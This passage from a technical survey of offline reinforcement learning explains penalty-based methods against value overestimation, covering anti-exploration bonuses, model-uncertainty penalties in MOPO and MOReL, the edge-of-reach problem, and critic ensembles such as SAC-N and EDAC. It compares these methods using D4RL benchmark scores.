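The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a policy π is from this reference. It is the average of ln π(a|s) − ln π_b(a|s) over the actions that π chooses. Suppose the algorithm maximizes the expected Q minus τ times this divergence. Since τ ln π_b = −αb − τ ln Z, the objective in each state is

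$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a) - \alpha b(s,a)\big] - \tau \ln Z(s) + \tau\,\mathcal{H}(\pi),$$

where 𝓗(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of its randomness. As τ goes to 0, the entropy term vanishes. The smallest bonus in the state dominates the sum Z, so τ ln Z(s) tends to −α minₐ b(s,a). The objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[Q(s,a) - \alpha\big(b(s,a) - \min_{a'} b(s,a')\big)\Big].$$

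Every state in the dataset has at least one recorded action, for which a well-trained bonus is about 0. The minimum bonus in that state is then also about 0, leaving Q − αb. The same substitution works in the bootstrapped target.

For example, suppose α = 1 and a state has one familiar action with a bonus of 0 and one unfamiliar action with a bonus of 2. At τ = 1, the reference policy picks the unfamiliar action 12 percent of the time, and a policy that always picks it incurs a KL penalty of 2.13. At τ = 0.1, the reference policy almost never picks it, and the penalty for always picking it is 2.00, the same as the bonus.

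The two penalties differ in states where every action is unfamiliar. The KL penalty compares actions only within a state, so it adds no extra penalty to a state where every action has a bonus of 5. Subtracting αb lowers the value of such a state by 5α, which also lowers the value of actions that lead there. This difference should be small for recorded states if the bonus is accurate.

The reference policy also need not be the behavior policy. Rezaeifar and colleagues note that when a problem is small enough to count state-action pairs, the bonus b = −(τ/α) ln n(s,a) would make the reference policy π_b proportional to the counts n, and so equal to the observed behavior frequencies. But this bonus depends on τ. As τ goes to 0, the penalty −τ ln n disappears for every recorded action and stays infinite for actions with n = 0, so the limit only bans unrecorded actions and ignores how common the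 recorded ones are. A bonus that stays fixed as τ shrinks, like the one in TD3-CVAE, still penalizes actions by different amounts.

### The autoencoder bonus

TD3 is a successor to DDPG, which failed offline in tests by Fujimoto and colleagues. TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the target, updates the actor less often than the critics, and adds noise to the next action. Rezaeifar and colleagues kept these features and subtracted the bonus in both the actor and critic objectives.

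The bonus comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a code and then tries to reconstruct the input from the code. Here the encoder receives a state and an action and outputs the mean and standard deviation of each of 12 numbers. The code is a random draw from that distribution. The decoder receives the code and the state and outputs an action â. Training reduces the difference between â and the recorded action, while a KL penalty keeps the distribution of the code close to a standard Gaussian. The bonus, before multiplication by α, is the squared reconstruction error:

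$$b(s,a) = \lVert a - \hat a(s,a) \rVert^2.$$

An action in Walker2d has only six torques, so a 12-number code could in principle hold an exact copy of any action, but the noise in the code and the KL penalty discourage exact copying. The decoder probably relies partly on which actions are usual in a given state, and so reconstructs an unusual action as something closer to a usual one.

If the decoder ignored the code and always returned one typical action ā for a given state, the bonus would be the squared distance from ā. The reference policy π_b would then be a Gaussian centered on ā with variance τ/(2α) in each dimension, and the KL penalty would pull the actor towards ā. Because the decoder does use the code, several different actions in the same state can have a low bonus.

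The score measures distance, so small deviations add little to it. A deviation of 0.1 in each of Walker2d's six torques adds at most about 0.06 if the decoder returns the original action. An action recorded a thousand times can have the same reconstruction error as one recorded ten times, whereas its penalty in pessimistic value iteration would be about ten times smaller. The bonus also varies slightly because the code is drawn at random, but Rezaeifar and colleagues found that this variation was only about 1 percent of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar actions.

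The autoencoder trains for 50,000 steps on the recorded state-action pairs, then stays fixed while the actor and critics train on batches of 256 recorded transitions. The penalty is computed for the actions the actor proposes and is differentiable with respect to them, so the actor can use its gradient to move towards less unusual actions.

### Detecting unfamiliar actions

Testing a novelty score requires examples of unfamiliar actions, which a dataset doesn't contain, so Rezaeifar and colleagues made them from Walker2d's medium dataset. For each recorded state-action pair, they kept the state and replaced the action with a uniformly random one, an action from another recorded pair, or the original action plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 or 0.5. They then compared histograms of the bonus for the recorded and altered actions.

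The autoencoder's error was mostly higher for random, shuffled and noisy actions than for recorded ones, and it grew with the amount of noise. RND distinguished them much less well, with little difference between its errors on recorded and random actions. Tests on the medium datasets for HalfCheetah and Hopper gave similar results. A penalty based on this version of RND would subtract about the same amount from every action, so it would barely change which action looks best.

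In the conference version, Rezaeifar and colleagues suggest that this is because Burda and colleagues designed RND for games with images as input, where a random convolutional network already picks out meaningful features, while a random network that receives a list of joint angles and torques does not pick out features that matter for the environment. The main counterexample was random expert distillation (RED), a 2019 method that scores actions in continuous control tasks with a random network. But RED learns from expert demonstrations, and it needed its networks tuned separately for each environment and an extra imitation term in its objective. Rezaeifar and colleagues argue that recognizing an expert's actions is a different problem from recognizing those of a mediocre behavior policy.

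The test has some weaknesses as evidence for either score. A shuffled action may be normal in its new state, so some overlap between the histograms is unavoidable. More importantly, the test alters actions at random, while an actor looks for actions with a high estimated value and a low bonus. The actor may therefore find the few unfamiliar actions that the autoencoder reconstructs well, even though they hardly show up in a histogram. A score that separates random actions well is also useful only if the actor can reduce it by gradient steps, which the test does not measure.

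### Reward scale and two coefficients

The reconstruction error is in squared units of action, so the right α depends on the size of the rewards. An offline agent has all its rewards in advance, which makes it easy to put different tasks on the same scale. Rezaeifar and colleagues rescaled every reward by

$$r \leftarrow \frac{r - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}},$$

where the minimum and maximum are taken over the dataset. Rewards then lie between 0 and 1, and at γ = 0.99 no true return can exceed 100. They add that this does not change which policies are optimal. That is true if episodes never end early. In Hopper and Walker2d, however, an episode ends when the robot falls, so adding a constant to every reward changes how much it is worth to stay upright.

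They also used separate coefficients for the actor and the critic, because this gave slightly better results. The actor maximizes Q − αₐb, and the critic's target subtracts α_c b. They tried all 25 pairs of values from 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10, and kept the pair with the best average over the tasks. This was αₐ = 5 and α_c = 1 for locomotion, and 10 for both coefficients in hand manipulation. The equivalence with a penalized reward requires equal coefficients, so the locomotion agent does not exactly maximize any discounted sum of r − αb.

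These coefficients give penalties much smaller than the bonus of 60 in the example. In the Walker2d histograms, the autoencoder's errors run up to about 2, so the actor's penalty is at most about 10 and the critic's about 2, while values can reach 100. Such a penalty could not cancel an overestimate of 40. It probably works by stopping overestimates before they grow. In the earlier example of a robot that waits, the critic valued waiting at 1 and an unseen action at 1.2, so the error kept growing. A penalty of 0.3 on the unseen action makes the actor prefer waiting. The target for waiting becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and its value shrinks towards the correct value of 0.

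Choosing one pair of coefficients for twelve tasks is much stricter than tuning for each dataset, but it still requires evaluating policies in the simulator. The search tried 25 pairs with three training runs per pair on each task, or 900 runs for locomotion alone, and scored the policies on the same tasks used for the final results. The final scores come from ten runs per task with the chosen pair.

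### Scores on D4RL

On the twelve locomotion datasets, TD3-CVAE averaged 50.3, compared with 52.3 for CQL and 25.0 for plain imitation. The scores for individual datasets vary much more. Each cell below gives TD3-CVAE's score first and CQL's second.

| Dataset | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 11.7 / 10.8 | 28.6 / 35.4 | 5.5 / 7.0 |
| medium | 55.9 / 58.0 | 43.2 / 44.4 | 68.2 / 79.2 |
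| medium-replay | 46.7 / 48.6 | 45.3 / 46.2 | 15.4 / 26.7 |
| medium-expert | 111.6 / 98.7 | 86.1 / 62.4 | 84.9 / 111.0 |

CQL scored higher than TD3-CVAE on nine of the twelve datasets, though often by only a point or two. Its average lead comes from Walker2d, and without that robot TD3-CVAE would be ahead by about 3 points on average. The autoencoder passed the detection test on Walker2d's medium dataset, but the agent still scored 11 points below CQL there. Separating recorded actions from random ones evidently does not guarantee a good policy.

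Rezaeifar and colleagues took the other methods' scores from Fu and colleagues, who ran three seeds and did not report the spread. TD3-CVAE's scores have standard deviations of up to 21 points between seeds. With ten seeds per task, its locomotion average has a standard error of about 1 point. If CQL's runs vary as much, the 2-point gap between TD3-CVAE and CQL has a standard error of about 2 points, so it is too small to tell which is better.

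The hand manipulation tasks use a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom to hammer a nail, open a door, spin a pen and move a ball. The data come from a human operator, an expert policy, or a mixture of demonstrations and a policy trained to imitate them. TD3-CVAE had the highest average score of the methods compared, at 42.6, against 40.3 for CQL, 39.6 for BCQ (Fujimoto and colleagues' method for extrapolation error) and 36.7 for imitation. Its lead over CQL is again smaller than the likely standard error, about 3 points by the same calculation.

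TD3-CVAE's manipulation average also depends on only half of the datasets. With human or mixed data for the hammer, door and ball tasks, it scored between −0.2 and 0.3, no better than a random policy. Most of its average comes from expert data, where imitation is already strong. It scored 128.9 on expert hammer data and 106.4 on expert ball data, compared with 125.6 and 101.3 for imitation. On expert door data it scored 59.4, far below CQL's 101.5, with a standard deviation of 35 between seeds.

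The locomotion results give better evidence that the agent does more than copy. On Walker2d's medium data it scored 68.2, while imitation scored 6.6. Rezaeifar and colleagues also found that the average bonus fell steadily during training. That alone could mean that the actor was only moving closer to the data, but then its return should have stayed near that of imitation.

The preprint claimed state-of-the-art performance, which the conference version reduced to competitive performance. Later agents score much higher. *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares TD3-CVAE's original scores with those of newer methods. On the same twelve locomotion tasks, SAC-RND, which adds a random-network penalty to soft actor-critic, averages about 75 and beats TD3-CVAE on every task except Hopper's medium-expert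 data.

The comparison is not exact, because the scores come from different papers and probably from different versions of the datasets. On Walker2d's medium-replay data, CQL scores 26.7 in Rezaeifar and colleagues' table and 81.8 in Chen and colleagues' table. But CQL's average over the twelve tasks differs by only about 4 points between the two tables, so these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 25 points. SAC-RND's success also means that the negative result on RND applies to a particular design. According to later experiments, the problem was the way that design combined state and action, which kept the actor from minimizing the bonus.

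## MOPO and MOReL: disagreement among environment models

A reward penalty would do almost nothing in TD3-CVAE, which trains only on recorded state-action pairs, but it can work if the critic also trains on unrecorded ones. Model-based offline methods train neural networks to predict how the environment responds to actions, then train the policy on simulated steps, which can include unrecorded pairs. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) subtracts an uncertainty estimate from each simulated reward. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) ends the simulation with a large negative reward when it reaches a pair on which the networks disagree.

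### Training on simulated steps

Each network in the ensemble takes a state and an action and outputs a Gaussian distribution, with a mean and a standard deviation for the reward and for each number in the next state. Training maximizes the likelihood of the recorded outcomes under this distribution.

MOPO takes the rest of its procedure from MBPO, an online algorithm. It starts from a random recorded state, lets the current policy choose an action, and draws the next state and reward from one of the networks. Repeating this for a few steps produces a rollout. Rollouts are short because each prediction starts from the previous one, so errors can build up. The actor-critic algorithm SAC then trains the policy on a mixture of recorded and simulated transitions.

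Suppose the delivery robot's policy chooses to drive on from the top of the stairs. The log contains no such step, but the networks can simulate it, so the critic trains on that state-action pair. Say the networks predict a reward of 0 and a next state that the critic values at 5, while their uncertainty about the step is 3. With a penalty coefficient of 2 and a discount factor of 0.9, the critic's target for driving on is 0 − 2 × 3 + 0.9 × 5 = −1.5. The robot turns back because turning back has a higher value, 1.

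Simulated steps help even without a penalty. On the twelve D4RL locomotion datasets, Yu and colleagues' scores average 4.1 for SAC, 23.5 for MBPO and 36.7 for MOPO.

### MOPO's lower bound

Yu and colleagues start from the difference between a policy's return in the learned model, η̂(π), and its return in the real environment, η(π). Let V be the policy's true value function, and let G(s,a) be the error that one wrong prediction causes:

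$$G(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\text{model}}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\text{real}}[V(s')].$$

Then

$$\hat\eta(\pi) - \eta(\pi) = \gamma \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\big[G(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

where the expectation follows the policy's path through the learned model. To prove this, consider running the policy in the model for j steps and in the real environment from then on. With j = 0 this gives the real return, and as j grows it approaches the model's return. Increasing j by one replaces a single real transition with a simulated one, which changes the return by one discounted G. Adding up the changes gives the formula.

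The algorithm can't compute G because it doesn't know V, but it can bound G. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, then V lies between 0 and r_max/(1 − γ), and |G| is at most r_max/(1 − γ) times the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Suppose u(s,a) is at least as large as this distance for every pair. MOPO replaces each reward with

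$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\gamma\, r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The return in this penalized model, η̃(π), is then no higher than the true return for any policy. If π̂ is the policy with the highest penalized return, then for every other policy π

$$\eta(\hat\pi) \ge \tilde\eta(\hat\pi) \ge \tilde\eta(\pi) \ge \eta(\pi) - 2\lambda \sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[u(s_t,a_t)].$$

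Like the guarantee for pessimistic value iteration, this one bounds the loss by twice the penalty along the path of a good policy, but here the policy follows that path in the learned model.

The theory justifies the form of the penalty better than its size. With γ = 0.99 and rewards up to 1, λ is 99, so a distance of 0.01 gives a penalty of 0.99, almost the largest possible reward. The bound is useless in a deterministic simulator, because the distance between a Gaussian prediction and the single true outcome is always 1, the maximum. Yu and colleagues also give a version that uses the distance between the predicted and true next states, but it requires an assumption about how smoothly V varies that they call generally impossible to verify.

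In practice, u(s,a) is the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts for the step, and the designer picks λ. Yu and colleagues state that this estimator has no guarantee. It also doesn't measure disagreement among the networks. A network's predicted standard deviation is meant to capture randomness in the environment, which more data would not reduce, although it may also be high where the network has had little data to fit. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this estimate, but treats return and uncertainty as separate objectives because a fixed coefficient needs careful tuning.

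### Does the penalty matter?

Yu and colleagues compared MOPO's penalty with three alternatives: ensemble disagreement (the largest distance between one network's mean prediction and the ensemble average), no penalty, and the model's true error, which they obtained from the simulator. They used two medium-replay datasets and two tasks that require new behavior. In the jump task, the data come from a HalfCheetah learning to run, and the rewards are recomputed to favor jumping while running. In the angle task, the data come from a four-legged robot learning to run straight ahead, and the new reward favors running at 30 degrees. The table gives average raw returns with standard deviations.

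| Penalty | HalfCheetah medium-replay | Walker2d medium-replay | HalfCheetah jump | Ant angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| learned standard deviation | 6,406 ± 35 | 1,916 ± 611 | 4,017 ± 144 | 2,531 ± 137 |
| ensemble disagreement | 6,449 ± 115 | 1,924 ± 752 | 3,577 ± 461 | 2,256 ± 288 |
| none | 6,409 ± 429 | 1,421 ± 359 | −981 ± 5,625 | 19 ± 49 |
| true model error | 6,984 ± 148 | not available | 3,819 ± 136 | not available |

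The table supports Yu and colleagues' conclusion that a penalty is essential, but only for the new tasks. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, the penalty does not change the average return, and on Walker2d it raises the return by less than the spread between runs. Knowing the true model error also helps little, so a better estimate of it would probably not have improved MOPO much on these tasks.

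On the new tasks, MOPO's model helped it beat the best recorded episodes, which scored 1,809 on the jump task and 2,312 on the angle task. MOPO nearly matched the best recorded episode at a target angle of 45 degrees, but failed at 60 and 90 degrees.

### MOReL's halt state

MOReL calls a state-action pair known if the total variation distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions is guaranteed to be at most a tolerance ε, and unknown otherwise. An unknown pair sends the agent to an artificial state called HALT, which it can never leave and where every step earns −κ. At γ = 0.99, these rewards sum to −99κ when discounted to the step that triggered the halt. A policy can therefore take actions that are missing from the dataset without penalty, as long as the model can predict their results.

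Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and κ = 1. Apart from errors in planning and in the estimated starting states, the learned policy's loss against the optimal policy is then at most

$$\frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon + \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big],$$

where T is the number of steps before the optimal policy first takes an unknown action. If T is 500, the second term is about 1.3, and if T is 100, it is about 73. Returns lie between −100 and 100, so the bound says much more about the first case. The first term is 39,600ε, which is close to that whole range even when ε is only 0.005. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no offline algorithm can avoid the loss from unknown actions, up to a logarithmic factor.

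Since the algorithm can't compute the distance to the true dynamics, MOReL trains four networks and labels a state-action pair unknown when the largest distance between any two of their predictions exceeds a tuned threshold. This distance is a novelty score, used only to sort pairs into known and unknown. Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty has the advantage of letting a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states.

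Without the halt state, the same learner matched older model-free methods at first, but on three of the four robots its return could fall quickly after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement. With the halt state, learning was stable, and the return in the pessimistic model never substantially exceeded the real return. MOReL averaged 64.4 on D4RL locomotion, compared with 54.9 for CQL and 36.6 for MOPO. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) point out in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that MOReL used a newer version of the datasets with better data, which may explain part of this lead.

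### Penalties compared with true model error

Lu and colleagues tested how well different penalties track the model's errors. In one test, they trained networks on one D4RL dataset and measured their errors on other datasets from the same robot. In another, they trained policies in the model without a penalty and kept the five whose returns in the model most exceeded their real returns. They replayed each state and action from the model in the true simulator and compared the next states. This second test is closer to actual use, because training without a penalty steers a policy toward the model's mistakes. The table shows rank correlations between penalty and squared error, where 1 means the penalty and the error rank the steps identically.

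| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other datasets | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| largest learned standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| largest pairwise difference (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The ensemble standard deviation treats the whole ensemble as one distribution, so it combines the networks' predicted noise with the disagreement between their means. Two other penalties, based on the likelihood each network assigns to the others' predictions, did much worse, with correlations between −0.02 and 0.50. All three penalties in the table lose accuracy on HalfCheetah when policies exploit the model. The algorithm subtracts the penalty from a reward, so the penalty must also be roughly the right size, but the linear correlations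 under exploitation are only 0.42 to 0.55.

Lu and colleagues then tested whether the penalties detect unfamiliarity or error. They labeled the 10 percent of simulated steps with the largest prediction errors and, separately, the 10 percent farthest from any recorded state-action pair. The ensemble standard deviation was higher for a high-error step than for a step outside that group 90 percent of the time, but higher for a distant step than for a closer one only 79 percent of the time. When the labels covered only the most extreme 1 percent of steps, the figures were 93 and 90 percent. A penalty that tracks error well can therefore be small for pairs far from the data.

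That could be a flaw, because neural networks sometimes map very different inputs to similar internal features, so a new input goes undetected. It could also be an advantage, because the policy can safely learn from an unrecorded step that the model predicts correctly. Lu and colleagues suggest that this may explain the success of model-based methods. A penalty on unfamiliarity alone would discourage such a step. Both explanations can be true for different inputs, and the correlations do not distinguish between them.

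In the same study, Lu and colleagues raised MOPO's average locomotion score from 34.2 to 65.2 by tuning the type of penalty, λ, the rollout length and the number of networks for each dataset. MOPO had tried only 1 and 5 for both λ and the rollout length. The tuned λ ranged from 0.21 to 39, and some rollouts lasted more than 40 steps. A single setting for all datasets, with rollouts of 20 steps and automatic adjustment of λ, scored 49.0.

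### The edge-of-reach problem

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a perfect model removes the need for a penalty, as it should if the penalty exists to guard against model errors. They replaced the learned networks with the true simulator and changed nothing else. Penalties based on uncertainty about the dynamics then become zero, so MOPO, MOReL and their successors all reduce to the same algorithm. MOBILE, a strong later method of this kind, averaged 96.7 over nine locomotion datasets with its learned model and penalty, but only 38.5 with the true dynamics and no penalty. On Walker2d's medium-expert data the score fell from 115.2 to 7.7, while the scores on the two smaller HalfCheetah datasets barely changed.

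Sims and colleagues trace the failure to short rollouts. Suppose a robot's recorded positions run from 0 to 10 meters, it can move at most 1 meter per step, and rollouts start from recorded positions and last 5 steps. Positions between 14 and 15 meters can then appear only at the end of a rollout. The critic uses their values in its targets but never trains on an action taken there, because no simulated step starts there. Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states. The error is the same extrapolation error as in ordinary offline learning, except that it comes from unfamiliar states rather than unfamiliar actions in familiar states.

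The size of the errors supports this explanation. Without a penalty, value estimates on Walker2d's medium-expert data exceeded 10 billion. At γ = 0.99, values that large would require rewards of about 100 million per step, but the learned model's rewards averaged 3.96, the same as the real ones. Sims and colleagues also built a small two-dimensional task with known dynamics, where the standard procedure failed in the same way. Correcting only the values of edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4 percent of the states in training, solved the problem.

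"The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning" proposes RAVL, which drops the dynamics penalty and uses the lowest estimate from an ensemble of critics. RAVL's average score was 93.8 with learned dynamics and 96.0 with the true dynamics. The paper suggests that the older penalties worked largely by accident, because model uncertainty tends to be higher far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also lie. MOPO's penalty and the variance of RAVL's critics had correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets. These modest correlations fit the explanation, but they don't show how much of the penalty's benefit comes from avoiding model error and how much from penalizing edge-of-reach states.

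The experiment also doesn't show that model errors are harmless, because the learned models for these robots are accurate over a few steps. Sims and colleagues accept that errors may matter more elsewhere. On a benchmark with camera images, they kept a dynamics penalty alongside the critic ensemble because it improved the results.

If short rollouts cause the trouble, longer ones should reduce the need for a penalty. At γ = 0.99, the value estimate at the end of a rollout has a weight of 0.95 in the return after 5 steps, but only 0.08 after 256. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, let a rollout continue until the disagreement among 100 networks exceeds the highest disagreement on the recorded data. Rollouts often lasted 64 to 512 steps. The agent, which remembers its history and can adapt during an episode,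 averaged 80.1 on D4RL locomotion without a penalty. Stopping rollouts much sooner, at the 90th percentile of recorded disagreement, cut the average to 22.5, and the critic's estimates rose far above the real returns.

Ni and colleagues then added a penalty back. Weak penalties left the average score at about 80, and the strongest lowered it to 57.4. However, they had tuned the other settings without a penalty, which favors the unpenalized version. Some datasets also improved greatly with a penalty, which raised the score on Hopper's medium data from 54.2 to 105.8. Their method still uses ensemble disagreement, but to decide where to stop trusting the model rather than to lower rewards.

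### Anti-exploration with a learned model

Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2024), in *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration*, combine simulated steps with the kind of penalty that TD3-CVAE uses. Their agent, MoMo, needs only one dynamics network, because a separate Morse network measures unfamiliarity. This network, f, maps a state and action to a list of numbers, and a fixed list t serves as its target. The certainty that a pair belongs to the data is

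$$M(s,a) = e^{-c\,\lVert f(s,a) - t\rVert^2},$$

where c sets how quickly certainty falls. Training raises M for recorded pairs and lowers it for uniformly random actions in recorded states. The penalty is −ln M, or c times the squared distance from t. This resembles random network distillation with a constant in place of the random network. A constant is easy to learn, so without the random actions the network could output t for every input and find nothing unfamiliar.

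MoMo subtracts the penalty in both the actor's objective and the critic's target, as TD3-CVAE does. This should also help with edge-of-reach states, because it lowers the value used at the end of a rollout, while MOPO's penalty only affects the rewards before that. But the Morse network is unreliable in states far from the data, since it trains only on recorded states. MoMo therefore multiplies the certainties along each rollout and stops the rollout when the product falls below a threshold, 0.95 for locomotion. If every step has a certainty of 0.99, the product is 0.951 after five steps, and the sixth step ends the rollout.

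With one setting for all twelve locomotion datasets, MoMo averaged 80.9, compared with 73.1 for a version without simulated steps. Lowering the threshold, which allows rollouts to stray farther, made the results worse. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt also removed the penalty from the critic's target while keeping it in the actor's objective, and the average fell to 70.7. The score dropped most on Hopper's medium-replay data, from 104.0 to 68.1. On the random datasets for HalfCheetah and Hopper, the agent did slightly better without the penalty. The actions in those datasets come from an untrained policy, so the Morse network has to distinguish random actions from other random actions, and its score is probably not very informative.

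## SAC-N, EDAC and MSG: disagreement among critics

An agent that does not model its environment can measure disagreement among its critics instead. It trains several critics on the same data from different random starting weights, and lowers an action's value when their estimates differ. The spread of these estimates is in units of return, and it can reflect errors that reach the critics through their bootstrapped targets.

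### The minimum as a penalty

SAC normally trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, raised the number of critics from 2 to N, changed nothing else, and called the result SAC-N. Leaving out SAC's bonus for random behavior, every critic trains towards the same target,

$$r + \gamma \min_{j=1,\dots,N} Q_j(s',a'),$$

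and the actor maximizes the minimum of the N estimates. The penalty therefore enters both objectives, as it does in TD3-CVAE.

The critics' estimates end up close together on recorded state-action pairs, but on an unseen action the lowest estimate can be far below the average. If the estimates were independent draws from a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation σ, the expected minimum would be approximately

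$$m - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{N - \pi/8}{N - \pi/4 + 1}\right)\sigma,$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The multiplier of σ is about 0.6 for two critics, 1.5 for ten and 3.0 for 500.

Suppose the critics' estimates have mean 10 and standard deviation 0.2 for a familiar action, and mean 12 and standard deviation 3 for an unseen one. With two critics, the expected minimums are about 9.9 and 10.2, so the actor picks the unseen action. With ten critics, they are about 9.7 and 7.5, so the actor picks the familiar one. The number of critics, N, therefore acts as a penalty coefficient, but raising the penalty this way takes a lot of compute, since going from 10 critics to 500 only doubles the multiplier on the standard deviation.

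An and colleagues checked this on HalfCheetah's medium data by measuring the gap between the average and the minimum of ten critics, for recorded actions and for uniformly random ones. The gap was much larger for random actions throughout training, and the difference grew with N. Random actions are an easy test, as they were for TD3-CVAE, so the scores in the table are stronger evidence. They are averages over four seeds on the medium datasets, with the number of critics in brackets. EDAC refines SAC-N and needs fewer critics.

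| Robot | Imitation | CQL | SAC (2) | SAC-N | EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 43.2 | 46.9 | 55.2 | 67.5 (10) | 65.9 (10) |
| Hopper | 54.1 | 61.9 | 0.8 | 100.3 (500) | 101.6 (50) |
| Walker2d | 70.9 | 79.5 | −0.3 | 87.9 (20) | 92.5 (10) |

On the twelve datasets used to test TD3-CVAE, the scores An and colleagues reported average 76 for both SAC-N and EDAC and 62 for CQL. They chose N separately for each robot, and sometimes for each dataset, by running the trained policies in the simulator.

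For 500,000 recorded state-action pairs from each medium dataset, they also measured the distance between the recorded action and the one the trained policy chose in the same state. SAC-N and EDAC chose from a wider range of actions than CQL did. The actor has a reason to leave a recorded action only if the new action's lowest estimate is higher, so there must be unrecorded actions on which the critics roughly agree. The scores suggest the critics are often right about these actions. On HalfCheetah's medium data, CQL scored 4 points more than imitation, while SAC-N scored 24 more. TD3-CVAE's reconstruction error tends to grow with distance from the usual actions, whether or not the critics can predict the new action's value.

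Taking the minimum for each action separately can be too pessimistic. Suppose one critic values two actions at 10 and 0, and another values them at 0 and 10. SAC-N gives both actions a value of 0, although both critics value a policy that picks each action half the time at 5. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show that SAC-N amounts to assuming that any combination of the critics' lowest and highest values is possible. For problems with discrete actions, they instead take the worst case over a smaller set, such as an ellipsoid fitted to the critics' estimates. They also object that ensembles often mix epistemic uncertainty with randomness in the environment.

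### Why Hopper needs hundreds of critics

SAC-N needs 200 to 500 critics on most Hopper datasets, but five or fewer are enough on the replay datasets, which contain more varied behavior. On Hopper's medium data, SAC-N scored 7.3 with 50 critics and 100.3 with 500. The formula for the expected minimum doesn't explain this jump, because its multiplier rises only from about 2.2 to 3.0. The formula assumes independent estimates, but An and colleagues found that the critics' errors were far from independent. Where SAC-N did badly, the critics' gradients with respect to the action pointed in similar directions.

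To see why this matters, suppose all critics agree on the value Q of a recorded action a. Let gⱼ be the gradient of critic j at a, which An and colleagues assume has length 1. At a nearby action a + kw, where w is a direction of length 1 and k is a small distance, critic j predicts about Q + k⟨w, gⱼ⟩. The variance of the predictions is then

$$k^2\, w^\top \mathrm{Var}(g)\, w.$$

If the gradients are nearly parallel, this variance is small in at least one direction. An and colleagues prove that if every pair of gradients has a cosine similarity of at least 1 − ε, the variance in some direction is at most k²ε/d, where d is the number of action dimensions.

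If two critics have gradients that point 10 degrees to either side of some direction, and the action moves a distance k along that direction, both predict a rise of 0.98k, so there is no penalty. If the action moves sideways, one predicts a rise of 0.17k and the other a fall of 0.17k. The penalty therefore blocks sideways moves but leaves open the direction in which predicted value rises fastest, which is where the actor will go. Adding a hundred critics with gradients between these two would not block that direction, because each would also predict a rise of at least 0.98k.

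An and colleagues' remedy, the ensemble-diversified actor-critic (EDAC), adds a term to the critics' loss that pushes the gradients apart at recorded actions:

$$\frac{\eta}{N-1}\sum_{i\neq j}\langle g_i, g_j\rangle,$$

where η sets its strength. Ideally the algorithm would maximize the variance in the worst direction, but that is expensive to compute. Reducing the sum above instead maximizes the total variance over all directions, which equals 1 minus the squared length of the average gradient. The cost grows only linearly with N. With two action dimensions, three gradients spaced 120 degrees apart are enough to make the minimum fall by at least 0.5k in every direction.

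EDAC matched SAC-N's scores with 50 critics on Hopper and 10 on the other two robots, though An and colleagues report that fewer were enough on Hopper. On an RTX 3090 graphics card, 1,000 training steps on Hopper took 21 seconds and 1.3 gigabytes of memory for SAC, 31 seconds and 1.8 gigabytes for EDAC, 38 seconds and 1.4 gigabytes for CQL, and 44 seconds and 5.1 gigabytes for SAC with 500 critics. The card evaluates critics in parallel, so hundreds of them take less time than one might expect, but a random-network penalty avoids most of the extra time and memory.

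The diversity term can also hurt performance. With 50 critics on Hopper's random data, the score fell from 25.3 without the term to 6.7 at η = 1 and 1.9 at η = 5. Random data cover many actions, so the critics can learn correctly how the value changes with the action, and the term probably pushes them away from that correct estimate. On the medium-replay data, the score stayed near 100 for η up to 2 and dropped to 20.6 at η = 5.

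A simpler way to create disagreement would be to reward the critics for spreading their values. An and colleagues tried this on Walker2d's expert data. With a weak reward the value estimates grew without limit, and with a stronger one they fell far too low. At the strongest setting, the standard deviation of the critics' values was 10.6 for recorded actions and 15.1 for random ones, compared with 1.2 and 10.5 under EDAC. The penalty was therefore large for every action, so the actor could not use it to identify which actions to avoid. The agent's return was 368, compared with 5,236 for EDAC.

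### When pessimism in the target raises values

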